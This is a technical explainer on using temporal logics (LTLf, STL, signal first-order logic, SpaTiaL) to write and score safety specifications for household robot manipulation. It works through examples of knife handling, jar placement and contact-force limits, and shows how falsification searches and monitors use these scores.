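# Temporal-logic safety specifications for robot manipulation and household tasks

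## What a safety specification is and how a failure search uses it

A safety specification for a robot is a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do, written so that a program can check it against a record of the robot's behavior. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such statements. It adds operators about time, such as "always" and "until", to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic, so that one formula can constrain a whole sequence of events. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into the design of computer systems in the 1970s, and roboticists later used it for jobs such as patrolling a building. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists rearranging objects, scooping soup and wiping among the recent uses of temporal logic in robotics.

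A program can use a household robot's safety specification to judge a finished run or to search for situations in which the robot will fail. The search goes much faster if the specification also gives a number for how close each run came to failure.

When a robot carries a kitchen knife from the counter past a person to a drawer, the program that turns its observations into motions is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a trained network. One run of the policy on one task is a rollout, and the recorded sequence of states or signal values from that run is a trace. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household manipulation, represents a trace as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, where each s is a state of the simulated world and each a is a robot action.

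A predicate is a basic statement about one moment that is either true or false, such as "the gripper holds the knife" or "the blade is at least 0.30 m from the person". The procedure that computes it from raw data is called its grounding. Grounding is fairly easy in simulation, where the program can look up where everything is. The benchmark *SafeManip* (2026) grounds its predicates in the simulator's object poses and contact lists, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors. A specification is a formula or set of formulas that every acceptable trace must satisfy. Peng and colleagues keep it separate from task success, so a rollout can complete the task, with the knife in the drawer, and still violate the specification.

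### Always, eventually and until

Three temporal operators carry most of the load.

- **Always p**, written G p or □p: p is true at every moment from now on. G(distance ≥ 0.30) keeps the blade 0.30 m or more from the person throughout.
- **Eventually p**, written F p or ◇p: p is true at some moment, now or later. F(in drawer) requires the knife to reach the drawer.
- **p until q**, written p U q: q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that. (holding) U (in drawer) rules out dropping the knife on the way.

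The until formula also rules out a robot that stands in the kitchen holding the knife forever, because q has to happen. Where that is too strict, authors use the weak until, which requires p to hold until q does, or forever if q never does.

Formulas can be nested inside one another. G(holding → distance ≥ 0.30) applies the distance rule only while the robot is holding the knife, and G(person in path → F stopped) requires the robot to stop eventually whenever a person is in the path. Of the three operators, a logic needs only "until" as a primitive, because the other two can be defined from it. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

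### From true-or-false to a margin

Plain temporal logic has no numbers in it. Somebody has decided beforehand what counts as "near", and the formula sees only the answer. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which works on real-valued signals directly and puts time intervals on the operators. Its grammar is short:

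φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula is either a numerical predicate or built from smaller formulas using negation, conjunction or a timed until. A predicate's function f can be any real-valued function of the signals x, and the knife predicate uses f(x) = distance − 0.30. "Or", "implies", G[a,b] and F[a,b] are abbreviations for combinations of these operators. In a later journal paper, Maler and Ničković give a timed example. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

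STL as introduced in 2004 gave only a yes-or-no answer. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Fainekos and Pappas replaced that answer with a distance for a related logic, metric temporal logic. The distance is how far the signal could move, at every moment, before the verdict changed. Donzé and Maler restated the measure for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), in the form that most tools now use. This number is called the robustness of the trace, written ρ, and can be computed with a few rules.

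| Formula | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the margin |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁) from t up to t′ |

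Suppose the blade must always stay at least 0.30 m from the person, and the four distances sampled in the trace are 0.80, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.62 m. Subtracting 0.30 m gives margins of 0.50, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.32 m. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest margin, which here is the 0.08 m from the third sample, when the robot was passing the person.

A second rule could require the knife to eventually come within 0.05 m of the drawer's center. If its successive distances from the center are 1.10, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.02 m, the margins are −1.05, −0.65, −0.25 and 0.03 m. "Eventually" takes the maximum, 0.03. The conjunction of the two rules takes the smaller of 0.08 and 0.03, so the whole specification scores 0.03 m. This score is the drawer rule's margin and no longer reflects the close pass. Both margins here are in meters, but a specification that also limits force or tilt has to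 compare meters with newtons or degrees.

A value of 0.08 m means that any other trace whose distance signal stays within 0.08 m of this one at every moment gets the same verdict, by a result of Fainekos and Pappas. A tracking error of 5 cm would not change the verdict. For a satisfied formula made only of "and" and "always", the computed number is exactly the distance to the nearest violation. With "or" and "eventually", it can underestimate that distance, which errs on the side of caution. Fainekos and Pappas give a case where the true distance is 2 and the rules return 1.

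The guarantee covers only the sampled times, but a real arm also moves between them. Fainekos and Pappas show that the verdict also holds in continuous time if the signal cannot change between samples by more than the margin. The four-sample knife trace is far from meeting this condition, since the distance changes by 0.17 m and then 0.24 m around its lowest point. The blade could have come well inside 0.30 m between samples, so a usable trace needs much finer sampling.

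A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This property is called soundness. If the robustness is zero, the trace may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, a blade at exactly 0.30 m satisfies "at or above 0.30" and violates "above 0.30", but both formulas score zero because the distance to a boundary doesn't show whether the boundary value itself satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas also give a formula that no signal can violate, "always, x is at least zero or at most zero", which scores zero on a signal that stays at zero.

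This kind of robustness measures only spatial margins. If the knife has to be in the drawer within ten seconds, runs that get it there after 4 seconds and after 9.9 seconds can get the same score. Donzé and Maler defined a separate time robustness to measure how much earlier or later events could happen before the verdict changed.

### The search loop

Falsification is the search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) defines the problem as finding an input for which a given model's output violates a given formula. The model can be a black box, so we can run a policy and record what happens without understanding its network. For the knife task, the input is the scene, and the loop goes as follows.

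1. Choose a scene: where the person stands, where the drawer is, how the knife lies on the counter.
2. Simulate the policy in that scene and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
4. Hand the scene and its score to an optimizer, which proposes another scene that it expects to score lower.
5. Repeat until a score falls below zero, which by soundness is a real violation in the simulator, or until the budget of simulations runs out.

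Suppose the first scene scores 0.41 m. The optimizer moves the person 20 cm towards the robot's route, and the score falls to 0.22. It then shifts the drawer to the left, but the score rises to 0.27, so it undoes that change. Turning the knife so that the blade points outward in the grip lowers the score to 0.08, and moving the person slightly again lowers it to −0.03. This fifth simulation is a counterexample that an engineer can replay.

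*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a standard test problem in which a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds, so the search has ten dimensions. With the first three throttle settings at full and the rest at zero, the car reaches 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. With all seven at full, it reaches 120.2, so the robustness is −0.21 and the input is a counterexample.

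The main reason to use a numerical score is that a true-or-false verdict would give that near miss the same label as a parked car. In the knife search above, the first four scenes all satisfy the rule, so a Boolean score would be true for all of them and give the optimizer no basis for choosing the person's new position over the old one. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting landscape in terms of "plateaus", wide flat regions where every neighboring input scores the same, and "narrow valleys", thin strips where the score suddenly drops. An optimizer on a plateau can do little better than guess.

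Some current searches on robots still use a Boolean signal. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. An optimizer proposes object positions, backgrounds, lighting and camera poses, and each scene's score is the policy's failure rate, computed by averaging over a success flag that is 0 or 1. The average distinguishes a scene that fails three times in ten from one that fails once, but estimating it takes repeated rollouts, and scenes in which the policy never fails still look identical. The flag also records whether the task was completed, while the knife example needs a measure of safety. The search excludes scenes with a 100% failure rate and looks for ones near the edge of what the policy can do. A knife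 search needs a similar limit, or it will put the person directly in front of the drawer and report a violation that no policy could have avoided.

The margin is also useful outside the search. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that computes STL robustness while a policy runs in simulation. The paper examines two VLAs that had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. Two rollouts ended with the pudding in nearly the same place, just inside the basket. The benchmark counted one as a success by 0.056 mm and the other as a failure by 14.9 mm.

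Robustness is still hard to minimize because its nested minimums and maximums give the score kinks and many local low points. The search therefore usually uses optimizers that need no derivatives, such as simulated annealing or evolution strategies. Deshmukh and colleagues add random restarts and occasionally accept a worse input to avoid getting stuck. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model propose the inputs, and on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically succeeded on the first attempt, before it had received any score. It did have the signal names, and names like "throttle" and "speed" are a strong hint. With any of these optimizers, a search that finds no counterexample proves nothing about untested scenes.

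### Where manipulation strains the method

Many of the early examples use signals such as speed and voltage, which mostly change gradually and have limits that an engineer can usually state. In a kitchen, signals can change abruptly, and their limits can be hard to state.

Contact is abrupt, so a margin computed from a contact signal jumps instead of changing gradually in a way that could guide the search. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical arm pushing a bowl, where the contact signal read about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it.

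Many important predicates are also discrete. All of those in Peng and colleagues' benchmark are true or false, and their monitor reports which rule a rollout broke and at which step, but not how close a clean rollout came to breaking one. A designer can fit such a predicate into STL by scoring it +1 or −1, but that brings back the plateaus. Sometimes a designer can replace the predicate with a continuous quantity. For example, "the knife is in the drawer" could become the depth of the knife below the drawer's rim. "The gripper is holding the knife by the handle" is harder to quantify, and it is not obvious what number should represent "the person has noticed the robot".

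The vagueness of household norms seems the deepest of these difficulties, because better signals would not remove it. The 0.30 m in the example is invented. "Handle knives carefully" presumably also covers which way the blade points and how fast it moves, and it has to permit handing the knife to somebody who asks for it, which the distance rule forbids. People watching the same run can also disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of them watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, and then set the cup down and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one a success. Writing a formula makes that disagreement explicit, but someone still has to pick the constants. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores simulated manipulation against STL rules, describes its own thresholds as auditable proxies for use in a simulator, not as limits for certifying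 hardware.

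## What finite-trace, signal and spatial logics can each state

The severity of some of these difficulties depends on the choice of logic. Three rules for a robot that tidies a kitchen illustrate the differences. The robot must keep a jar on the table until the jar is closed. Anything it releases must settle within 5 seconds. At the end of the job, the knife must lie fully inside the drawer. The jar rule is about order, the settling rule about time and the knife rule about geometry, and each of the logics below handles one of them more naturally than the others.

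### Order: temporal logic on finite traces

Pnueli designed linear temporal logic (LTL) for programs that may run forever, so its formulas apply to infinite sequences. A rollout stops. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out what the same formulas mean on a sequence that has an end. This version of the logic is called LTLf. It combines true-or-false predicates with "and", "not", "next" and "until", and "always" and "eventually" are abbreviations as before. With the positions of a trace numbered from 0 to last, the two basic temporal operators have these definitions:

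- **next p** is true at position i if i < last and p is true at i + 1.
- **p U q** is true at position i if q is true at some position j, where i ≤ j ≤ last, and p is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

De Giacomo and Vardi show that "eventually always p" and "always eventually p", which differ on infinite traces, both mean "p is true at the last position" on finite ones. Someone who wants a released jar to come to rest and stay there might write G(released → F G still). If the robot releases the jar during a finite trace, this formula checks only whether the jar is still at the final step, so a jar rocking on its base passes if the recording stops at the turning point of a swing.

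*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a formula that an infinite trace can satisfy but a finite one cannot. For example, it could require a robot to open a drawer at some point, follow every opening with a closing and every closing with an opening, and never do both at once. A robot that runs forever can comply, but in a finite run nothing follows the last opening or closing. A smaller problem is that the rule G(pouring → next not released) fails on every trace that ends while the robot is pouring, because there is no next step. Using "weak next" instead, which is always true at the last position, fixes this.

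The jar rule has a similar problem with "until". Three traces, each three steps long, show how the ordinary, or "strong", until (U) differs from the weak until (W).

| Trace | on table U closed | on table W closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open on table, open on table, open on table | violated | satisfied |
| open on table, closed on table, closed in the air | satisfied | satisfied |
| open on table, open in the air, closed in the air | violated | violated |

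In the top row, the robot does nothing. This violates the strong until, just as lifting an open jar does, because the jar never gets closed. It satisfies the weak until, which is why Peng and colleagues chose that form for their jar tasks. They also required that the jar never fall or tilt by more than 30°. But their released plain-text files write the weak until as U, so anyone who pastes a formula into a standard tool is likely to get the strong version.

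Inaction should sometimes count as a violation. A robot that lights a stove must later turn it off, and G(stove on → F stove off) is rightly violated if the robot instead stands idle until the recording ends. The jar formula constrains nothing after the jar has been closed for a single step, so the robot may then lift the jar and open it in the air. The stricter G(on table or closed) rules that out.

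### From a formula to a monitor

A program can check the jar rule with a three-state machine called a finite automaton. The automaton starts in the "waiting" state and reads the trace one step at a time.

1. If the jar is closed, the machine moves to "discharged" and stays there.
2. If the jar is open and on the table, the machine remains in "waiting".
3. If the jar is open and off the table, the machine moves to "rejected" and stays there.

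The strong and weak versions of the rule share this machine. They differ only in whether a trace that ends in "waiting" passes.

For an arbitrary LTLf formula, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same input. They then convert it to a deterministic automaton and delete every state that cannot reach an accepting state. The first two steps can each increase the automaton's size exponentially, but the result is still tiny for rules with two or three predicates.

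The states deleted in the last step correspond to bad prefixes. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines a bad prefix, for infinite sequences, as a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the formula. "Open on the table, open in the air" is a bad prefix for the jar rule, since closing the jar later doesn't undo the lift. A monitor usually has a single rejecting state for all bad prefixes, which it can never leave.

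A monitor on a running robot has only the beginning of a trace, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) distinguishes this prefix from a completed trace. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts for unfinished runs: permanently violated, violated for now, permanently satisfied and satisfied for now. In the jar machine, "rejected" means permanently violated and "discharged" means permanently satisfied. "Waiting" means violated for now under the strong until and satisfied for now under the weak until.

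If an idle rollout fails the strong rule, it fails because the recording ended, so a violation report can't identify a particular step that caused the failure. Peng and colleagues released only rules built from "always" and the weak until, so that every violation has a bad prefix and their monitor can identify the step at which it happened. A failure search could also stop a simulation at that step to save computing time, but Peng and colleagues let their simulations continue because they also want to know whether the robot completes the task.

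The 2020 paper then covers rules about other rules. It uses linear dynamic logic on finite traces, an extension by De Giacomo and Vardi that adds regular expressions without raising the complexity class of the main reasoning problems. This logic can express the rule that once the jar rule is permanently violated, the robot must put the jar back on the table. Household norms include many such second-best duties, which a list of prohibitions leaves out.

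LTLf has no notion of real time. If the simulator records 20 steps a second, "within 5 seconds" becomes "within 100 steps", and that formula means a different time limit if the recording rate changes. LTLf also cannot describe geometry, so "the knife is fully inside the drawer" is a single predicate, and the difficult part, defining "fully", is left to the predicate's grounding.

### Real time and margins

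In signal temporal logic the settling rule can be written with its deadline:

G(released → F[0,5] G[0,2] (speed ≤ 0.01))

Within 5 seconds of every release, the object must begin a 2-second stretch of moving no faster than 1 cm/s (0.01 m/s). The English rule doesn't give the 2-second duration or the speed limit, so whoever writes the formula has to supply both. To score a release, a program finds the object's top speed in each 2-second stretch that starts within those 5 seconds, then subtracts the lowest of these top speeds from 0.01 m/s. If the lowest is 0.004 m/s, the margin is 0.006 m/s.

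Evaluating the formula requires 7 seconds of recording after each release. Peng and colleagues end a rollout once the goal has held for 10 consecutive steps, which would probably be far too early. Adding a timed rule to an existing benchmark may therefore require longer rollouts.

Tumova and colleagues note that verification and automatic controller construction are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL. Metric temporal logic is a compromise. It has time intervals but uses true-or-false predicates instead of thresholds, and methods based on discrete graphs still apply to it. Undecidability mostly doesn't matter for a failure search, because the search only scores traces it has already recorded.

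The simulator's treatment of time matters more. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote safety rules for language-model agents in two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and AI2-THOR. They deliberately left out timed constraints, which need accurate progression of time and scheduling of events, because they judged both to be unavailable in current simulators of this kind. One of their examples therefore requires only that a stove that is on is eventually off, so an agent that leaves it burning for three hours still complies.

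Their reason seems sound for environments in which "open the fridge" is a single step with no realistic duration. It is weaker for physics simulators, which advance a clock by a fixed amount at every step. SafeVLA-Bench, for example, scores STL rules in simulated manipulation. Even there, how much 5 simulated seconds tell us depends on how accurately the simulator models the friction and damping that bring the jar to rest.

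SENTINEL also uses computation tree logic, whose formulas apply to a tree of possible runs instead of one trace. Such a formula can require that the robot be able to stop safely from every state it might reach. A formula about a single trace cannot express this, because a trace records only what the robot did.

### Remembering a value

The settling rule uses a speed threshold as a stand-in for what its author probably wants, which is for the jar to stay wherever it comes to rest. An STL predicate compares signal values from a single moment with constants, so the formula would have to specify the resting height in advance. For the same reason, plain STL cannot bind a value at one moment and reuse it later, which a rule like "put the jar back within 1 cm of where you picked it up" requires.

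An engineer can work around this by storing the pick-up position in the monitoring program and supplying the distance from it to the STL formula as an extra signal, but part of the rule is then in code that a reader of the formula won't see.

Signal first-order logic has variables for times and for values, and its formulas can apply "there is" or "for all" to either. The variables do not range over objects, so "every knife in the kitchen" must be expressed another way. The logic gave only yes-or-no answers until 2026, when *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues) gave the full logic a robustness score. The comparison a < b has the score b − a, and "not" and "or" work as in STL. "There is" takes the highest score over all permitted values of its variable, and "for all" takes the lowest.

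Their main example is bounded stabilization. Whenever a switch turns on at time t, a signal f must settle into a band around some level r within 10 time units and remain in it for 8:

∃r ∃c ∈ [0,10] ∀d ∈ [0,8]: |f(t + c + d) − r| ≤ 0.5

The value of r is not fixed in advance. For each 8-unit window, the best r is halfway between the highest and lowest values of f, so the window scores 0.5 minus half the range of f. The whole formula gets the score of the best window. In the example, the switch turns on at times 1 and 12. After time 1, the signal settles to a constant value and the score is 0.5, the highest possible. After time 12, the signal oscillates. The window with the smallest range runs from 19 to 27, where f varies between 1.75 and 3.0, so the score is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak and raising the troughs by 0.125 each would just bring the signal into the band.

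For the jar, f would be its height above the floor, with a band of ±5 mm, a deadline of 5 seconds and a window of 2 seconds. If the height varies between 0.912 and 0.918 m in the best window, half the range is 3 mm and the margin is 2 mm. The calculation also returns the resting height r, 0.915 m. Because the specification accepts any r, a jar that has fallen and lies motionless on the floor also satisfies it, with the full 5 mm margin, so a separate rule against dropping is needed.

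STL with "freeze" quantifiers (STL*) is a smaller extension that can record a signal's current value for later comparison, which would be enough for putting the jar back. Chalupa and colleagues note that signal first-order logic can state more than STL*, including constraints on a signal's rate of change at a single instant. Another extension of STL adds sliding time windows and can state bounded stabilization, but it cannot bind a time or a value and reuse it. It therefore cannot require that when signal f rises, signal g must rise afterwards and take the same time to rise, to within 10%. A rule that two grippers close on a tray at nearly the same rate would have this form.

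The extra expressive power makes live monitoring harder because a formula may depend on an unbounded future. Chalupa and colleagues handle formulas with a bounded response time by rewriting them to refer only to the past. The restriction to bounded response times matters less when checking finished rollouts in a failure search.

### Shapes and positions

"The distance from the knife to the person" does not specify which points on each to measure between. SpaTiaL, a spatio-temporal logic from Pek, Schuppe and colleagues (2023), builds its predicates from relations between objects with shapes. In their kitchen example, the robot must put a fork to the right of a plate, and an "until" rule limits when it may put a cinnamon bun on the plate.

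*Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the predicates with their scores and combines them with STL's temporal operators. It represents objects as convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. The clearance between two objects is the distance between them if they are apart, and the negative of their overlap depth if they intersect.

| Relation between objects i and j | Score |
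| --- | --- |
| i is close to j | allowed distance − actual distance |
| i is far from j | actual distance − required distance |
| i touches j | tolerance − absolute value of the clearance |
| i is left of j | left edge of j − right edge of i − required gap |
| i and j are aligned | tolerance − (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their headings |

The touching score rises gradually as a gripper approaches a cup, so it avoids the plateau that a true-or-false contact flag would create. The alignment score, which has no unit, could constrain which way a blade points. A tolerance of 0.1 allows an angle of about 26°.

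The knife rule needs containment, which SpaTiaL writes enclIn(knife, drawer). Every point of the knife must be inside the drawer by at least a margin δ. The score is

ρ = −δ − max sd(u, drawer), taken over all points u of the knife,

where sd is the distance from u to the drawer's boundary, counted as negative inside. Suppose the drawer measures 0.40 by 0.50 m seen from above, the knife is 0.30 m long and 0.04 m wide, and δ is 0.01 m. The knife lies lengthwise, 6 cm to one side of the center. Its tip and heel are the points closest to the boundary, 0.10 m from it, so the score is −0.01 + 0.10 = 0.09 m. If the knife now slides 12 cm towards the front, 2 cm of the handle sticks out, the largest signed distance is +0.02, and the score is −0.03 m. A predicate that checked only the knife's center would have passed it.

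Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SpaTiaL*, a paper mainly about translating English into SpaTiaL, illustrate containment with a cheaper score that treats each object as a circle:

ρ = (r_drawer − δ) − (distance between centers + r_knife)

A circle around the knife has a radius of about 0.15 m, and the largest circle that fits in the drawer has a radius of 0.20 m. With the knife 6 cm off center, the score is 0.19 − 0.21 = −0.02 m. The score is therefore a violation, even though the knife's true outline is inside the drawer's with 9 cm to spare. A search using these circles would collect false counterexamples for every long, thin object.

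Even with exact outlines, a knife in the drawer looks the same from above as one on the counter over it, so the rule also needs a condition on height. A mug with a handle is not convex, so a single convex shape around it also covers the empty space inside the handle.

The 2026 version makes these scores differentiable, so that a program can compute how a small change in an object's position would change the score. Ordinary geometry software decides overlap by branching, which leaves the gradient zero or undefined. Luo and colleagues replace the branching with smooth formulas, and the maximum of several numbers with

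τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(x_N/τ)),

which approaches the true maximum as τ shrinks to zero. The minimum gets the mirror image of this formula.

Smoothing can change the sign of a score. If a knife keeps a margin of exactly 0.03 m for 100 steps and τ is 0.01, the smoothed minimum is 0.03 − 0.01 × log 100, or about −0.016, which falsely indicates a violation. A search that uses smoothed scores should therefore confirm each counterexample with the exact ones. The gradient is also less directly useful for finding failures than for planning a trajectory. It shows how the score depends on the positions in the trace, which a planning program chooses itself. A failure search instead varies the starting scene, and the physics and the policy determine how that scene affects the positions.

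Graph-based spatial temporal logic lacks margins but allows reasoning about the rules themselves. Liu, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *A graph-based spatial temporal logic for knowledge representation and automated reasoning*, represent a scene as a layered graph. A "parent" link connects a cabinet to a cup that belongs in it, and a "neighbor" link connects objects in the same layer that are closer than a set threshold. The logic defines directions by comparing the objects' extents along three axes. Each axis allows 13 relations, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during", giving 2,197 combinations.

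The same relations apply to time, so they can describe handing over the knife, which the 0.30 m rule forbids outright. The "overlap" form of until requires the robot alone to hold the knife, then the robot and person together for a given interval, then the person alone. The verdict is either true or false, so the knife with its handle sticking out of the drawer must count as either in the drawer or not.

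In return, Liu and colleagues show that satisfiability is decidable, and they check it with a standard solver for propositional logic. An author can therefore find out before any simulation whether a set of rules contradicts itself, in which case every rollout would fail. LTLf allows the same check. However, the logic needs a graph to be supplied. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2020) applies the logic to setting a table and assumes that the objects and their part-whole relations are known, and that the robot has reliable object detection and accurate position tracking.

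For a failure search, it looks most practical to use automata for rules about order, and STL with SpaTiaL's predicates wherever a distance or an angle can guide the optimizer. Signal first-order logic is worth its extra difficulty when a rule depends on a remembered value.

| Logic | What it can state | Margin for search | Data it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTLf | Order of events: the jar stays on the table until closed | No, but it can give the step of a violation | True-or-false predicates at each step |
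| Computation tree logic | What remains possible: a safe way to stop still exists | No | Many runs merged into a tree |
| STL | Deadlines and thresholds: speed below 1 cm/s within 5 seconds of release | Yes | Numerical signals with accurate times |
| Signal first-order logic | Remembered or unknown values: the jar settles at some height | Yes | The same signals, with a rule for filling in values between samples |
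| SpaTiaL | Relations between shapes: the knife lies fully inside the drawer | Yes | Position, orientation and outline of every object |
| Graph-based spatial temporal logic | Part-whole, neighbor and direction relations, and overlapping intervals | No | Known objects and part-whole relations, with tracked 3D positions |

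## Writing contact events and force limits as formulas

After choosing a logic, the designer still has to decide how to score contact. The rule "never touch the glass" can be written as G ¬touch, where touch is a true-or-false contact flag. If the score is +1 when the rule holds and −1 when it is broken, an arm that passes 40 cm from the glass gets the same +1 as one that passes 2 cm from it. Any contact scores −1, whether the arm brushes the glass or knocks it off the table.

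The jump remains even if a better sensor reading replaces the flag, because the mechanics also change at contact. Johnson, Burden and Koditschek (2015), in *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems*, model a robot that makes and breaks contact as a system that switches instantaneously between modes, one for each set of active contacts. A practical fix is to use one continuous quantity before contact and another after it.

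### Distance first, then force

Before contact, the natural signal is the signed distance d between the surfaces of the arm and the glass, and the rule becomes G(d > 0). The two passes above now score 0.40 m and 0.02 m. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses clearances of this kind to steer a robot hand towards an object among obstacles. In one comparison, the lowest obstacle score was +17.4 mm for the paper's controller and −29.8 mm for an unfiltered controller, which drove the wrist into the obstacle.

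Distance is of little use after contact, because a physics engine stops solid bodies from overlapping by more than a sliver. A brush and a hard knock both score about zero. The contact force f does separate them, but a force rule such as G(f ≤ 20 N) has the opposite weakness, since its margin is 20 N for every run that never touches the glass. A joined score s uses each signal where it varies:

- s = d / (1 m) while the arm and the glass are apart
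- s = −f / (20 N) while they touch

| Run | Flag | Lowest distance | Force margin | Lowest s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes 0.40 m away | +1 | 0.40 m | 20 N | 0.40 |
| Passes 0.02 m away | +1 | 0.02 m | 20 N | 0.02 |
| Brushes the glass at 5 N | −1 | about 0 | 15 N | −0.25 |
| Knocks the glass at 60 N | −1 | about 0 | −40 N | −3 |

The joined score is negative exactly when the arm presses on the glass, so its sign matches the verdict on "never touch". It stays above −1 exactly when the force stays below 20 N, so it can also be used for a rule that allows gentle contact. The choice of 1 m and 20 N doesn't change how the runs rank, since any run that touches the glass scores below any run that misses it. The choice would matter in a formula that covered several objects.

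The sign of the score can still disagree with the verdict. Johnson and colleagues note that some fast simulation methods let contact forces arise before the bodies meet. A trace might then contain a force of 3 N at a distance of 1 mm, which is contact if judged by force but not if judged by distance. The monitor needs a single definition of contact, such as f > 0.5 N, for both the verdict and the score.

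Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, used a joined score to search for dangerous worker behavior around an industrial arm and a mobile robot. Their risk value r has three cases:

- r = 0 if the robot is slower than a set speed, typically 250 mm/s
- r = e^(−d) if it is faster and not touching the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it is faster and touching the worker, where F is the estimated collision force and F_max the limit for that part of the body

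A run's score is its highest r. A threshold of 1 forbids all contact at speed, and a threshold of 2 forbids only contact above the force limit. Huck and colleagues used 1.7, which corresponds to 70% of the limit. The threshold minus r works like robustness, except that the low-speed case gives the wrong sign for some rules. A robot that slowly presses somebody's hand against a cupboard has zero risk by this measure, so a household version should drop the low-speed case.

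With 500 simulations, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous action sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for random search. The guided search also tried sequences close to the normal workflow first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the joined score. A variant that sampled sequences in proportion to their initial risk did worse than random search in both cases because it used simulations on low-risk sequences.

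Later work adapted the idea to other purposes. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) uses a metric built from the same quantities to grade behaviors that a more abstract model has already flagged as unsafe. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) fixes the distance term at 1 inside a minimum distance and at 0 beyond the robot's reach. These constant values are reasonable for a live risk estimate, but they reintroduce plateaus at both ends of the range, where the distance term can't guide a search.

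### Contact as an event

Many rules are about the moment when contact begins. Chalupa and colleagues define a rising edge of a true-or-false signal as a time when the signal is 1 after being 0 throughout some interval just before. In a sampled trace, that means touching now and not touching at the previous sample. Writing the edge as ↑touch, a rule that the force must stay below 15 N for 0.2 seconds after every new contact is

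G(↑touch → G[0,0.2] (f ≤ 15))

If the rule concerns only the first touch, the weak until can express it:

¬touch W (touch ∧ G[0,0.2] (f ≤ 15))

The robot never has to touch the object, but if it does, the force must stay within the limit for 0.2 seconds, starting at the first sample with contact. At 20 samples a second, this window contains five samples, counting both endpoints. If the measured forces are 4, 9, 14, 11 and 8 N, the force margin is 1 N because the 14 N peak is 1 N below the limit.

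Both formulas lose information when a program scores them mechanically. An implication gets the larger of two scores, the one for "there is no edge" and the one for the force condition. A first contact at 55 N has a force margin of −40 N, but if the flag counts as +1 or −1, the formula scores −1, the larger number. A contact at 17 N, with a margin of −2 N, also scores −1. In their example, Chalupa and colleagues evaluate only the right-hand side of the implication, and only at times when an edge occurs. A monitor for contact rules can do the same, so that it reports −40 for the 55 N contact.

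Contact flags also flicker. Fingers closing on a cup may touch it, lose it and touch it again within a few steps, and each touch produces a new edge. Enwerem and colleagues describe contact as the one event that a smooth distance field cannot express, and they use hysteresis to switch into their contact mode. With hysteresis, a monitor could register contact when the force rises above 2 N and end it only when the force falls below 0.5 N. *SafeManip* applies short persistence windows to its predicates where needed to ignore brief simulator noise.

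### Peak force, sustained force and impulse

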